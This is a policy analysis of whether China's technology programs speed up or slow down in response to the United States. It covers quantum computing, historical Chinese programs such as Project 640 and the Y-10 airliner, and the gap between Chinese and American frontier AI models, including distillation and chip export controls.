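Better algorithms have since undermined several of these claims. In November 2021 a team including researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences reproduced Google's 2019 task in 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. By June 2024 another group had done it in 86 seconds, faster than Google's Sycamore processor. Hangleiter knows of no one who has simulated the later random circuit experiments, although it may be possible to simulate USTC's first one.

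Claims based on boson sampling have held up less well. Many photons get lost in the machine, and ordinary computers can exploit this loss to imitate the results. Turyshev (2026), in *Quantum Technologies*, finds that allowing for loss removed the original claim for Jiuzhang 3.0, the 2023 version. Hangleiter counts every boson sampling experiment except the latest as simulated. *Gaussian boson sampling* (2026), however, still lists Jiuzhang 2.0 and 3.0 among the standing claims.

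USTC designed Jiuzhang 4.0 to overcome photon loss. *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) estimates that the best known algorithm would need more than 10<sup>42</sup> years on the most powerful supercomputer. No American group is competing closely in Gaussian boson sampling, so USTC measures its progress there against classical computers.

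### Error correction

Useful quantum computers will need error correction, which spreads one *logical* qubit across many physical ones. Adding physical qubits reduces errors only if they are reliable enough; otherwise it increases them. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported in August 2024 that Google had passed this reliability threshold with a 105-qubit processor. USTC's equivalent journal paper, cited in *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), came out at the end of 2025, about 16 months after Google first posted its paper and a year after Google's journal publication.

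The next step is to compute with logical qubits instead of only storing information in them. In June, *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reported logical operations at Zhejiang University. USTC followed in July with a 107-qubit chip, described in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026). In October, *Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (2026) reported both storage and computation on a chip with a layout that IBM developed. Quantinuum and Microsoft had created 12 logical qubits with trapped ions by 2025. The hardware and error-correcting codes differ too much for a lag in months to be meaningful.

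Counting physical qubits doesn't solve this problem, because the count is a poor guide to how long a calculation a machine can run. The American company Atom Computing has built a machine with 1,180 qubits made of single atoms, while China's first commercial machine of this type, Hanyuan-1, has 100. Since then, Chinese developers have unveiled a machine with two separate arrays of atoms (Bradley (2026), in *China unveils first-of-its-kind 'dual-core' quantum computer*). According to China News Service, they also unveiled a prototype in November 2026 that can connect to others.

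### Did Google make China hurry?

Federici says Google's 2019 announcement and American sanctions on Huawei and supercomputing labs created a sense of urgency in China. Xi Jinping held a Politburo study session on quantum technology a year after the announcement. But China had announced its megaproject on quantum communication and computing in 2016, so Google didn't trigger it. China's Jiuzhang also came too soon after Google's Sycamore to be mainly a reaction to it, and boson sampling experiments had already been growing for years.

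The money was slow to arrive. In 2021 Lu Chaoyang, a leader of the Jiuzhang project, told *New Scientist* that the national project was not moving fast because not all Chinese scientists were convinced. "We're still waiting for the real money," he said, in a remark that The Wire China's *The Quantum Panic* (2025) quotes. Scientists often say they need more money, but Lu said this two years after Google's claim and five after the megaproject's announcement. If Google's claim made Chinese leaders hurry, the money had not yet reached one of their best laboratories, and Lu's explanation for the delay was domestic.

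American export controls may have had more effect on parts of the supply chain. In May 2024 the United States blacklisted USTC and Origin Quantum, a Hefei company that builds quantum computers. Days later Origin announced a domestic replacement for a Japanese component. Origin must have started work on the part well before then, though it may have done so with the risk of sanctions in mind.

American work on quantum computing has not slowed down so far, so there has been no test of whether China's program would slow down too. Chinese groups have used American results as benchmarks, but this doesn't show that they would stop improving their machines without those results. Jiuzhang 4.0 is some evidence that they would continue.

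### Sensing

Sensing offers even less evidence about pace. China began building a large underground facility for atomic measurements in 2019, and its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for breakthroughs in precision measurement. Federici links this priority to military uses such as navigation without GPS and finding submarines. Pan has admitted that China started late and trails developed countries. ITIF (2024), a Washington think tank, judges the two countries about equal, while Federici reports that experts put the United States ahead.

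China's work on quantum sensing seems to be driven by military needs and an existing gap, and its published goals come from Chinese plans. There is no well-documented delay or American slowdown to compare these with. Sensing covers many separate devices, so China could be following American work on one and its own plan on another.

### The $15 billion figure

Reports of a quantum race often rely on McKinsey's *Betting big on quantum*, a June 2022 chart that said China had committed $15.3 billion in public money to quantum computing, eight times as much as the United States. PostQuantum's *The $15.3 Billion Number That Everyone Cites and Nobody Can Verify* found that McKinsey has never published its method for the estimate. Lu, who would know at least USTC's share, guessed that the real figure was about a quarter of McKinsey's. China has not disclosed the megaproject's budget.

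The total apparently covers more than computing. The Quantum Insider's *China's Quantum Sector Sees Investment Surge as Larger Funding Rounds Return* (2026) says the total includes the communication network, satellites and an estimated $10 billion for the national laboratory in Hefei. MERICS could confirm only 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) for the laboratory's initial construction. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, suspect the $10 billion figure came from a translation error, since Chinese and English group large numbers differently.

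If Lu is right, China has spent less than $4 billion. The US government spent about $5.1 billion between late 2018 and 2024, and American companies spent much more than Chinese ones. Lu may not know about military or provincial money, so the true Chinese figure could be higher.

The larger number is useful to people seeking American funding. Kim and Monroe (2024), both founders of the American quantum computing company IonQ, used it in *America is the undisputed world leader in quantum computing* to warn that the United States could lose its lead. Olivier Ezratty, a French author on quantum technology, told The Wire China that American consultants amplify the Chinese threat to justify more investment in the United States.

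### The American law and the Chinese company labs

Congress passed the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018 to "ensure the continued leadership of the United States" in the field. China's Micius satellite and Beijing–Shanghai link were already working, and the law was probably partly a response to China. It also built on earlier American policy, since the White House had published a national framework for quantum research in 2016. The Trump administration committed $1.2 billion over five years, according to Fortune (2019).

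Chinese advisers then took the American law as a model, so each country has used the other's program to argue for its own. In 2024 a report from two Chinese research organizations named the lack of a similar national framework as China's biggest problem in quantum technology.

Chinese companies have been less persistent than the state. Alibaba closed its quantum laboratory in November 2023 and donated the equipment to Zhejiang University. Baidu gave its laboratory to a Beijing research institute in January 2024, while state-backed laboratories continued their work. Google and IBM were still investing, so the Chinese companies weren't following an American retreat. Federici says the government reportedly pressed companies to close their labs so that it could centralize control.

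Investors have since returned. After China named quantum technology a "future industry" for the 15th five-year plan, investment reached 3.2 billion yuan in the first three months of 2026 by MERICS's count, more than in all of 2025. Cheung puts the quarter's total at 2.2 billion yuan, so the size of the surge is uncertain.

The plan puts quantum technology second among eight frontier technologies and covers all three branches. Ministries and provinces set more precise targets. Anhui, the province that includes Hefei, aims for 1,000 applications of quantum technology by 2027 and 3,000 by 2030. In January 2025 the industry ministry invited developers to build a control system for at least 1,000 qubits by 2026. The 1,000-qubit figure may have come from abroad, since IBM had already released a chip with 1,121 qubits, but the ministry set its own deadline.

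## When has China slowed or dropped a major program, and why?

Historians mostly write about the Chinese programs that succeeded, which makes China look steadier than it is. Suppose China started 20 large programs and dropped ten of them. If eight of the successful programs became famous but only two of the dropped ones did, four-fifths of the famous programs would be successes. Looking for programs that China gave up helps correct this bias.

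Chinese engineers hoped to launch the country's first satellite before October 1, 1959, but that January China put the project on hold so that they could gain experience with small research rockets, according to NBR (2024), an American research institute. China revived the project in 1965 and launched a satellite in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union were expanding their space programs throughout the pause, so China wasn't responding to a foreign slowdown.

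### Deng's cuts

When Deng Xiaoping took charge in the late 1970s, he promised to modernize agriculture, industry, science and technology, and the military. According to *Understanding the Dragon Shield* (MacDonald and Ferguson, 2015), the military was clearly the lowest priority. China was already spending 7 to 10 percent of its GDP on defense. The military modernization in its ten-year plan would have cost another $300 billion, roughly a year's GDP, and the leadership dropped it.

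Austerity hurt some strategic programs more than others. Deng ended the Shuguang space capsule in 1978. That year he also directed resources to intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, according to the encyclopedia article *ASAT program of China*. China tested a missile able to reach the continental United States in 1980 and a submarine-launched one in 1982, but deployed very few of either. The 863 Program of 1986 was an exception to the austerity.

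By 1982 Deng also no longer expected an early nuclear war between major powers, according to Roberts (2003) in *China and Ballistic Missile Defense*. The military had already been the lowest priority for several years, so the economic argument seems to have come first. His reduced fear of war probably made the cuts easier to sustain.

The United States was increasing its military spending in the 1980s, so a Chinese program that followed the American pace should have sped up. But China then feared the Soviet Union more. Roberts reports that some Chinese analysts saw Reagan's missile shield as an appropriate answer to the Soviet missile build-up, and some in the military reportedly called it "the deterrent of deterrents". An American build-up that kept Soviet forces occupied could even make China safer. The decade shows that China doesn't automatically match American spending, but it is weaker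 evidence of how China responds to a build-up directed against it.

### Project 640

Mao raised the idea of a defense against ballistic missiles in December 1963, before China had tested its first atomic bomb, according to *640工程* (刘, 2018), a popular Chinese history of the program. He argued that China could not match its enemies in numbers of nuclear weapons and should work on defense. He wanted a group of people to do nothing else. He said it wouldn't matter if they failed, or if they succeeded and China never used the result, because the Great Wall hadn't been much use either.

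By 1966 Project 640 had five branches: interceptor missiles, a giant gun, lasers, warning radars, and research on how warheads reenter the atmosphere. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, Premier Zhou Enlai approved assigning a whole missile academy to missile defense and anti-satellite work. But the Cultural Revolution removed many of the program's leading scientists.

The program's size is unclear. Roberts cites one of its engineers as saying that China had spent about $100 million on it by around 1977, or less than $8 million a year. Roberts also quotes the political scientist Evan Medeiros, who mentions a team of only eight to ten scientists who carried out feasibility studies. Medeiros relied on conversations with a missile engineer, who may have been describing only part of the program.

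On March 19, 1980, Deng ordered an end to the whole project. The space ministry formally closed it in 1982, keeping only research on laser damage and on the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions. Medeiros dates the cancellation to 1983 and says the program had few successes because of high technical barriers and China's backwardness.

American restraint is a possible cause because the United States had largely given up its own missile defenses by then. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The United States shut its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976. 刘 writes that the treaty and better relations with Washington had a direct and important influence on Project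 640, along with technical demands, cost and need. The encyclopedia article *Anti ballistic missile* offers what sounds more like a guess than a finding, that China "seemingly" considered the program unnecessary after the treaty and the American closure.

The timing only modestly supports this explanation. China cancelled a short-range interceptor in 1973, soon after the treaty, and its anti-missile laser in 1976, the year the American site closed. But the laser had technical problems that its designers couldn't solve, and China finished a large warning radar that year. China also kept working on the main interceptor until about 1980, almost eight years after the treaty.

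The treaty also left China's need for a missile defense mostly unchanged. It limited defenses rather than missiles, so American and Soviet missiles could still destroy Chinese cities. It made China's own missiles more likely to reach their targets, which may have encouraged China to spend money on them instead of on defenses. Deng's 1978 instructions fit that reasoning, but there is no direct evidence that he had the treaty in mind.

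The two superpowers had also kept working on missile defense. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the U.S. Army's research program aimed to keep the country ready to deploy a defense if necessary, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1980* (1983). Roberts also found very little evidence that foreign defenses had influenced Project 640, although in 1967 the United States had proposed a system specifically to stop Chinese missiles. If the American program had so little effect on China's while it was growing, its closure probably wasn't decisive.

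Liu's claim still deserves some weight, because Chinese historians of the program have little reason to credit a foreign treaty. But it is also more flattering to say the project ended because the world had become safer than because the interceptor didn't work. American restraint may have contributed, but technical failure, cost and Deng's other priorities are enough to explain the decision.

China resumed missile defense research in the 1980s, but MacDonald and Ferguson say its potential interest in deploying a defense waned in 1991, after Washington scaled back Reagan's missile shield in January and the Soviet Union collapsed in December. This is a second sign of American influence, though they don't separate the effects of the two events. The lull was short. Roberts found that China accelerated and expanded its missile defense work between 1992 and 1998. By then the United States had used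 regional missile defenses in the Gulf War, which gave Chinese planners a new concern.

### The Y-10

China began developing the Y-10, a four-engine jet airliner, in August 1970, according to Shine's *China aviation history*. It first flew on September 26, 1980. Only one Y-10 flew, and it was already out of date, according to Key.Aero. It made 130 flights, totaling 170 hours, before China retired it in 1984 (AirlineReporter, 2013).

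The aircraft had political and technical problems. AirlineGeeks' *Built to Fail* (2017) reports that critics still called it a symbol of Maoism in 1984 and wanted Chinese companies to adopt Boeing and Airbus products. The aircraft would also have had to compete with the Boeing 767, which was far better in range, durability and electronics. It is less clear who made the final decision than it is for Project 640.

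By then China had an alternative in Western equipment. The CIA's *China's Civil Aviation* (October 1984) described the country as using it to expand its civil aviation. Officials in Shanghai were exploring work for the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas before the Y-10 program ended, and the two sides reached a deal in 1985. Shanghai workers then assembled McDonnell Douglas airliners in what would have been the Y-10 factory.

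American progress helped end China's Y-10 airliner program. Chinese engineers had spent ten years getting the Y-10 into the air while Boeing improved its own aircraft, and China could buy the better product. If American manufacturers had stopped improving their airliners in 1970, the Y-10 would have had a better chance. The opposite happened in China's chip industry, where Chinese toolmakers gained customers after the United States restricted what Chinese factories could buy.

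### The giant collider

In September 2012, Chinese physicists proposed a machine to study the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives other particles mass. European researchers had announced the particle's discovery two months earlier. The Circular Electron Positron Collider (CEPC) would smash particles together in a ring 100 kilometers around. Scientific American puts its cost at 36.4 billion yuan ($5.2 billion), compared with $17 billion for a similar European project, the Future Circular Collider (FCC).

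Chinese planners have turned the CEPC down at least twice. In 2016 the physicists sought up to 800 million yuan for research under that year's new five-year plan, but the proposal failed a review by the planning ministry, according to China Daily (2016). They received a science ministry grant of 35 million yuan instead. They then completed detailed designs and hoped to start construction in 2027, but in October 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences declined to put the collider forward for the 15th five-year plan.

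Fabiola Gianotti, then head of the European laboratory CERN, told reporters that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had chosen a smaller, lower-energy collider instead (Taipei Times, 2025). She didn't give a reason, though cost is a likely one. CERN was still seeking approval for its own planned machine, the Future Circular Collider (FCC), so the Academy was not following a European decision to pull back.

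The CEPC's leader, Wang Yifang, told CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025) that his team would submit its proposal again in 2030 unless CERN's member states approved the European FCC first, "in which case we will seek to join FCC, and give up CEPC". Slides by Lou (2026), in *CEPC规划及与CERN-FCC合作态势*, show that the team announced in June 2026 that it intended to join the FCC and would adapt its detector for the European machine. It would submit the Chinese collider again only if CERN failed to win approval by 2028 or 2029.

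Wang's team would give up its own collider if Europe's moved ahead and try again if Europe's were delayed, which means it has a negative *k* in Richardson's equation. But the team doesn't control the money, and the government may reject the collider again even if Europe drops out. Joining the FCC would also give the team much of what it wanted, because physicists can share a collider and publish what they find, whereas a country can rarely share a rival's weapons.

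### Sorting the causes

The table shows which causes the evidence supports for each program. A dash means there is little or no evidence for that cause.

| Program | Money | Politics | Technical problems | Lower threat | Foreign purchase or partnership | Rival's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite, 1959 | — | — | Yes | — | — | — |
| Shuguang capsule | Yes | Yes | — | — | — | — |
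| Military modernization, 1980s | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | — | — |
| Project 640 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Possible |
| Y-10 | Possible | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | — |
| Giant collider | Likely | — | — | — | Possible | — |

None of these cases clearly shows China slowing or dropping a program mainly because a rival held back. Project 640 comes closest, followed by the brief loss of interest in missile defense in 1991, but both also had other causes.

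The neutron bomb is a small counterexample, because China kept working on it during an American pause. President Jimmy Carter postponed American production in 1978, and Ronald Reagan restarted it in 1981. Zhu Guangya, the Chinese leadership's chief go-between with the scientists, met Deng Xiaoping and other leaders in 1978 and 1979 to discuss priorities, according to NDU Press, and related tests began in 1982. The American pause was only partial, though, and China was still trying to learn how to build the weapon.

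These programs are far from a complete list. A thorough search would have to cover every project in China's long-range science plans, including the secret ones. China's rivals have also seldom held back for long, so China has had few chances to follow their example. The lack of a clear case in which China slowed because a rival did is therefore only weak evidence that it would ignore a long foreign slowdown.

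China later returned to much of what it dropped. It revived its satellite project after six years, crewed spaceflight after fourteen, and missile defense research after about six. In 2008 it founded a new company to build large airliners. The American missile shield helped revive missile defense research, and fear of losing international standing helped revive crewed spaceflight. There is therefore better evidence that foreign activity helped restart Chinese programs than that foreign restraint helped stop them.

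## What sets the pace of Chinese frontier AI?

Unlike China's space agency, the country's leading AI companies rarely publish target dates years ahead. Observers usually judge their pace by how far their models trail the best American ones. This measure is imperfect because the gap also changes when American companies speed up, slow down or hold back a release.

### Two months or eight

In April 2026 a US government testing center, CAISI (2026), evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The two evaluations differed mainly in their choice of tests, as a few of CAISI's scores show.

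| Test | Questions public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC) | Yes | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Limited access | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | No | 78% | 44% |

Both models get nearly everything right on the public tests in the table, so the better model can score only slightly higher. Developers can also train models toward public tests, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions have spread across the internet. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any scores. CAISI's figure is therefore more credible, although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on chips.

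Percentages make the gap look smaller still. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Caixin Global (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates of about 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released another model in September. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap differently, so the higher figure in May probably doesn't mean that Chinese models fell further behind. Neither organization's percentages can be converted into months.

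A modest difference in scores can also mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's overall scale. At that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek's model would solve it half the time.

The same disagreement arose in July, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with American models on two independent indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which mostly weights short programming problems and tasks that a model carries out as an agent. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which accounts for how hard each test is, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score that put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The first index may be a better guide to everyday usefulness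 and the second to general ability.

Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best American models at hacking, one of the abilities that most worries governments. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On another test, the American models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 cases, and K3 did so in none.

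Chinese insiders disagree about the gap too. Zhang Yaqin, an AI researcher at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it was two to three months. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put it at six to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang blamed a shortage of computing power, which he has some reason to stress because his lab wants more chips. But Chinese companies also gain customers and investors by appearing level with American ones, so his admission is hard to dismiss.

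Among models that the public can use, the broader tests suggest that China trails the United States by four to eight months. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. An estimate in the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months after the release of Kimi K3, down from six to nine. Labs in both countries have released stronger models since, so these figures are slightly out of date.

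### Models still inside the labs

Public tests don't cover models that a company has finished but not released. Anthropic's employees could use a version of its Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, and selected partners got it in April. In June the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as about equally capable. An observer who compared only public models would have dated that level of ability about three and a half months too late.

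Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, so the true gap isn't necessarily three and a half months wider. But scaling01 suspects that American labs were already holding back their best models in July because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities. If so, some of China's apparent progress in 2026 came from American companies delaying releases, and the gap between released models is a poor measure of how fast Chinese labs were moving.

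The figures above measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Another measure is how long Chinese models will take to match the best American model. By extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to partners. That forecast assumes the trend continues, which new restrictions on Chinese labs have made less certain.

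The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese labs have therefore improved at roughly the American speed for several years. As with two programs that settle at the same level in Richardson's model, the similar speed doesn't show whether one side is following the other. Labs in both countries could be benefiting from the same advances in chips and published research.

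*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) proposes dividing Chinese capabilities by where they come from. Some rest on domestic computing power, talent and data. Others depend on the United States, through smuggled chips, hired researchers, espionage or the use of American models. Only the second group would suffer directly if American labs had less to offer or guarded it better.

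### What Chinese labs learn from American ones

Some American discoveries spread simply because a product shows that they work. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply copy it. But DeepSeek knew that the approach worked, much as China's bomb designers knew in 1960 that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

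Chinese developers also use American models more directly through *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a paper from November 2024, two months after o1 appeared, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 selected o1 answers into 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to improve a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

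The American model can be an old one. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, then almost two years old, to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. Chinese developers could therefore continue some of this work for a while even if American companies released nothing better.

Views differ widely on how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. At an event held by CFR, an American think tank, the analyst Chris McGuire said that distillation let companies skip a significant part of an enormously expensive training process at almost no cost. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued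 in effect in testimony to a US House committee that distillation can improve a model only so far (Chan 2026). He pointed to original methods that Chinese labs have published and that American researchers recognize.

The most specific estimate is from DeepSeek researchers, who reportedly calculated in October 2026 that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag from between three and six months to nine. By that estimate, distillation would shorten the lag by three to six months. The News International, which reported the estimate in *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), doesn't say how it learned of the calculation.

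American companies have begun to block distillation, which seems to have delayed at least one Chinese model. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed that date, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said that better American safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. New limits on computing power could push the release into 2027, according to the same report (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

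The GLM-5.5 delay is good evidence that American actions can slow Chinese AI, though the account relies on anonymous sources and the delay had more than one cause. It resembles what happened when the Soviet Union withdrew from China's nuclear program in 1960, because in both cases Chinese engineers lost help they had been counting on. It is less like a Chinese response to a slower rival, because Z.ai still wanted to release the model as soon as it could.

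There is less evidence about hiring. Researchers who return from American companies bring knowledge with them, but it is hard to say how many months that saves. China also has plenty of its own talent. Chan notes that Chinese researchers made up to half of those represented at a leading AI conference in 2022.

### Chips at home and abroad

Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, considers computing power, or *compute*, the chief limit on Chinese labs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis that puts the total processing power of Huawei's AI chips at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei could increase its output and still lose ground, because Nvidia's is growing so fast. The paper also argues that a lab with less compute can run fewer experiments, so it finds fewer ways to make its models more efficient.

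Anthropic has a clear interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter export controls, which it says could help secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding accuses the company of ignoring contrary evidence. He is especially skeptical that powerful AI will arrive within two years and spread almost immediately. If powerful AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, China has time to build its own chip supply, and export controls that push it to do so look less wise.

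Ding's criticism doesn't really challenge the claim that Chinese labs are short of compute, which Liang and Chan both support. Chan reports that domestic chips made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese company, plans to make 500,000. But each chip is considerably weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips without the lithography machines that export controls keep them from buying.

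Money is another constraint. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese labs to make their models more efficient. DeepSeek and Moonshot have redesigned parts of their models to use less computing power and memory. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. This efficiency probably helps explain how Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones, but American labs look for the same savings and can use them to build larger models.

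Chinese companies have rented advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centers, which let them use the chips without importing them. On November 19, 2026, the United States began to require licenses for such access, starting at roughly the computing power of 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal to use newer Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases. People familiar with the company said it expects to need a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents overseas. By that forecast, rented foreign chips account for about half of its speed. Other companies may depend on them less, and Moonshot may find substitutes it hasn't thought of yet.

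Smuggling is harder to measure because smugglers hide it. Chan lists it among the likely reasons that Chinese labs have kept up, alongside overseas computing, efficiency and distillation, but doesn't estimate how much it contributed. The four also partly replace one another, since a lab with fewer chips has more reason to distill. Adding up separate estimates would therefore exaggerate how far behind China would be without them.

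### Dozens of competitors

Chinese labs also push one another. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Several of the Chinese labs compete for the same customers. On OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many companies' models, DeepSeek had the most-used model in the month to early October 2026, Z.ai the third and Tencent the fourth. The phone maker Xiaomi had two models in the top ten.

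Investors have rewarded progress far more than current sales. According to CAISI, Z.ai was worth $7 billion when it listed its shares and $65 billion by July 17, 2026, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. A company valued at about 600 times its sales needs to keep convincing investors that it will grow. In November, with GLM-5.5 late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model a quarter of the planned size. Z.ai said GLM-5.4 could match much larger models. Competition may have encouraged the company to release something instead of waiting, though nobody there has said so publicly.

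The rivals can also help one another progress faster, because many publish their methods and release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify. Z.ai and other labs, for example, have adopted a DeepSeek design that reduces the cost of processing long texts. Such sharing may become less common, since Anthropic sees signs that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private.

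Domestic competition gives a Chinese company a reason to keep moving when American ones slow down. Moonshot, for example, would still lose customers to DeepSeek if it waited. The older state programs seldom had several domestic teams competing to sell the same product. We have no good estimate of how many months this competition saves.

### The 2017 plan and AI Plus

The New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet published in July 2017, called for the country to keep up with the world's advanced level by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs and lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

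These dates follow the five-year planning calendar, but the goal for 2030 is a rank among countries, which China could reach more easily if American progress slowed. Like many Chinese technology plans, the document set more precise targets for the industry's size than for the technology's capabilities.

AI Plus, a policy the cabinet issued in August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI. It aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, in areas from science and industry to public services. It also calls for better underlying models but sets no date for them to match American ones. A company could help meet the main targets with cheap, reliable models that are some months behind the frontier.

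Government support for distillation fits these priorities. Reuters found that official documents encourage it as a way to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but contain no instruction to distill American models. Chan says robotics and other physical uses of AI are a key target of a new $138 billion state-backed investment fund. Beijing's push on chips, by contrast, could raise the limit on frontier training, even if officials mostly want the chips for other uses.

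### Is China trying to build general intelligence?

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In Chan's view, they want AI to make factories, hospitals and government more productive. Chinese labs concentrate on efficiency partly for this reason and partly because they lack the chips and money to compete on size.

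Several of the leading companies say they want more than that. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal since the company's early days. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate aim was superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Chan acknowledges that both companies talk about AGI but thinks they are unrepresentative of the industry. But they are two of the companies that matter most for frontier AI.

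Talk of AGI also attracts investors and talented staff, so what companies build is better evidence of their aims. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion. Few factories or offices need a model that large. A company could still use one to train smaller models for ordinary uses, so size alone doesn't prove that it is pursuing AGI. But the size of these models does show that Chinese labs are still trying to reach the frontier despite the cost.

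The evidence about Chinese leaders is less clear. In April 2023 the Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI. Anthropic argues that the Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power, and cites tens of billions of dollars in state funding for AI and chips. But a government could spend that much for economic and military reasons without believing in AGI.

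Chinese models can advance quickly even if the country's leaders and AI companies have different goals. Beijing can want wider use of AI while DeepSeek pursues AGI, as long as DeepSeek's models are also useful to Chinese industry. Disagreement would matter more if the companies needed much more money or state-controlled computing power for their largest models. Officials would then have to decide whether to use chips for a frontier model or for the services that AI Plus is meant to spread.

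## How did China respond when American labs began to slow in 2026?

Chinese officials, advisers and company leaders have mostly rejected the idea of slowing down. It is harder to tell what Chinese labs will do, because the American slowdown so far consists of short interruptions at two companies. The longest began in November and became public only on November 30.

### From a petition to a delay

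In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not call for a slowdown yet. They wrote that companies and countries faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and employees of Anthropic, Google and Meta, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

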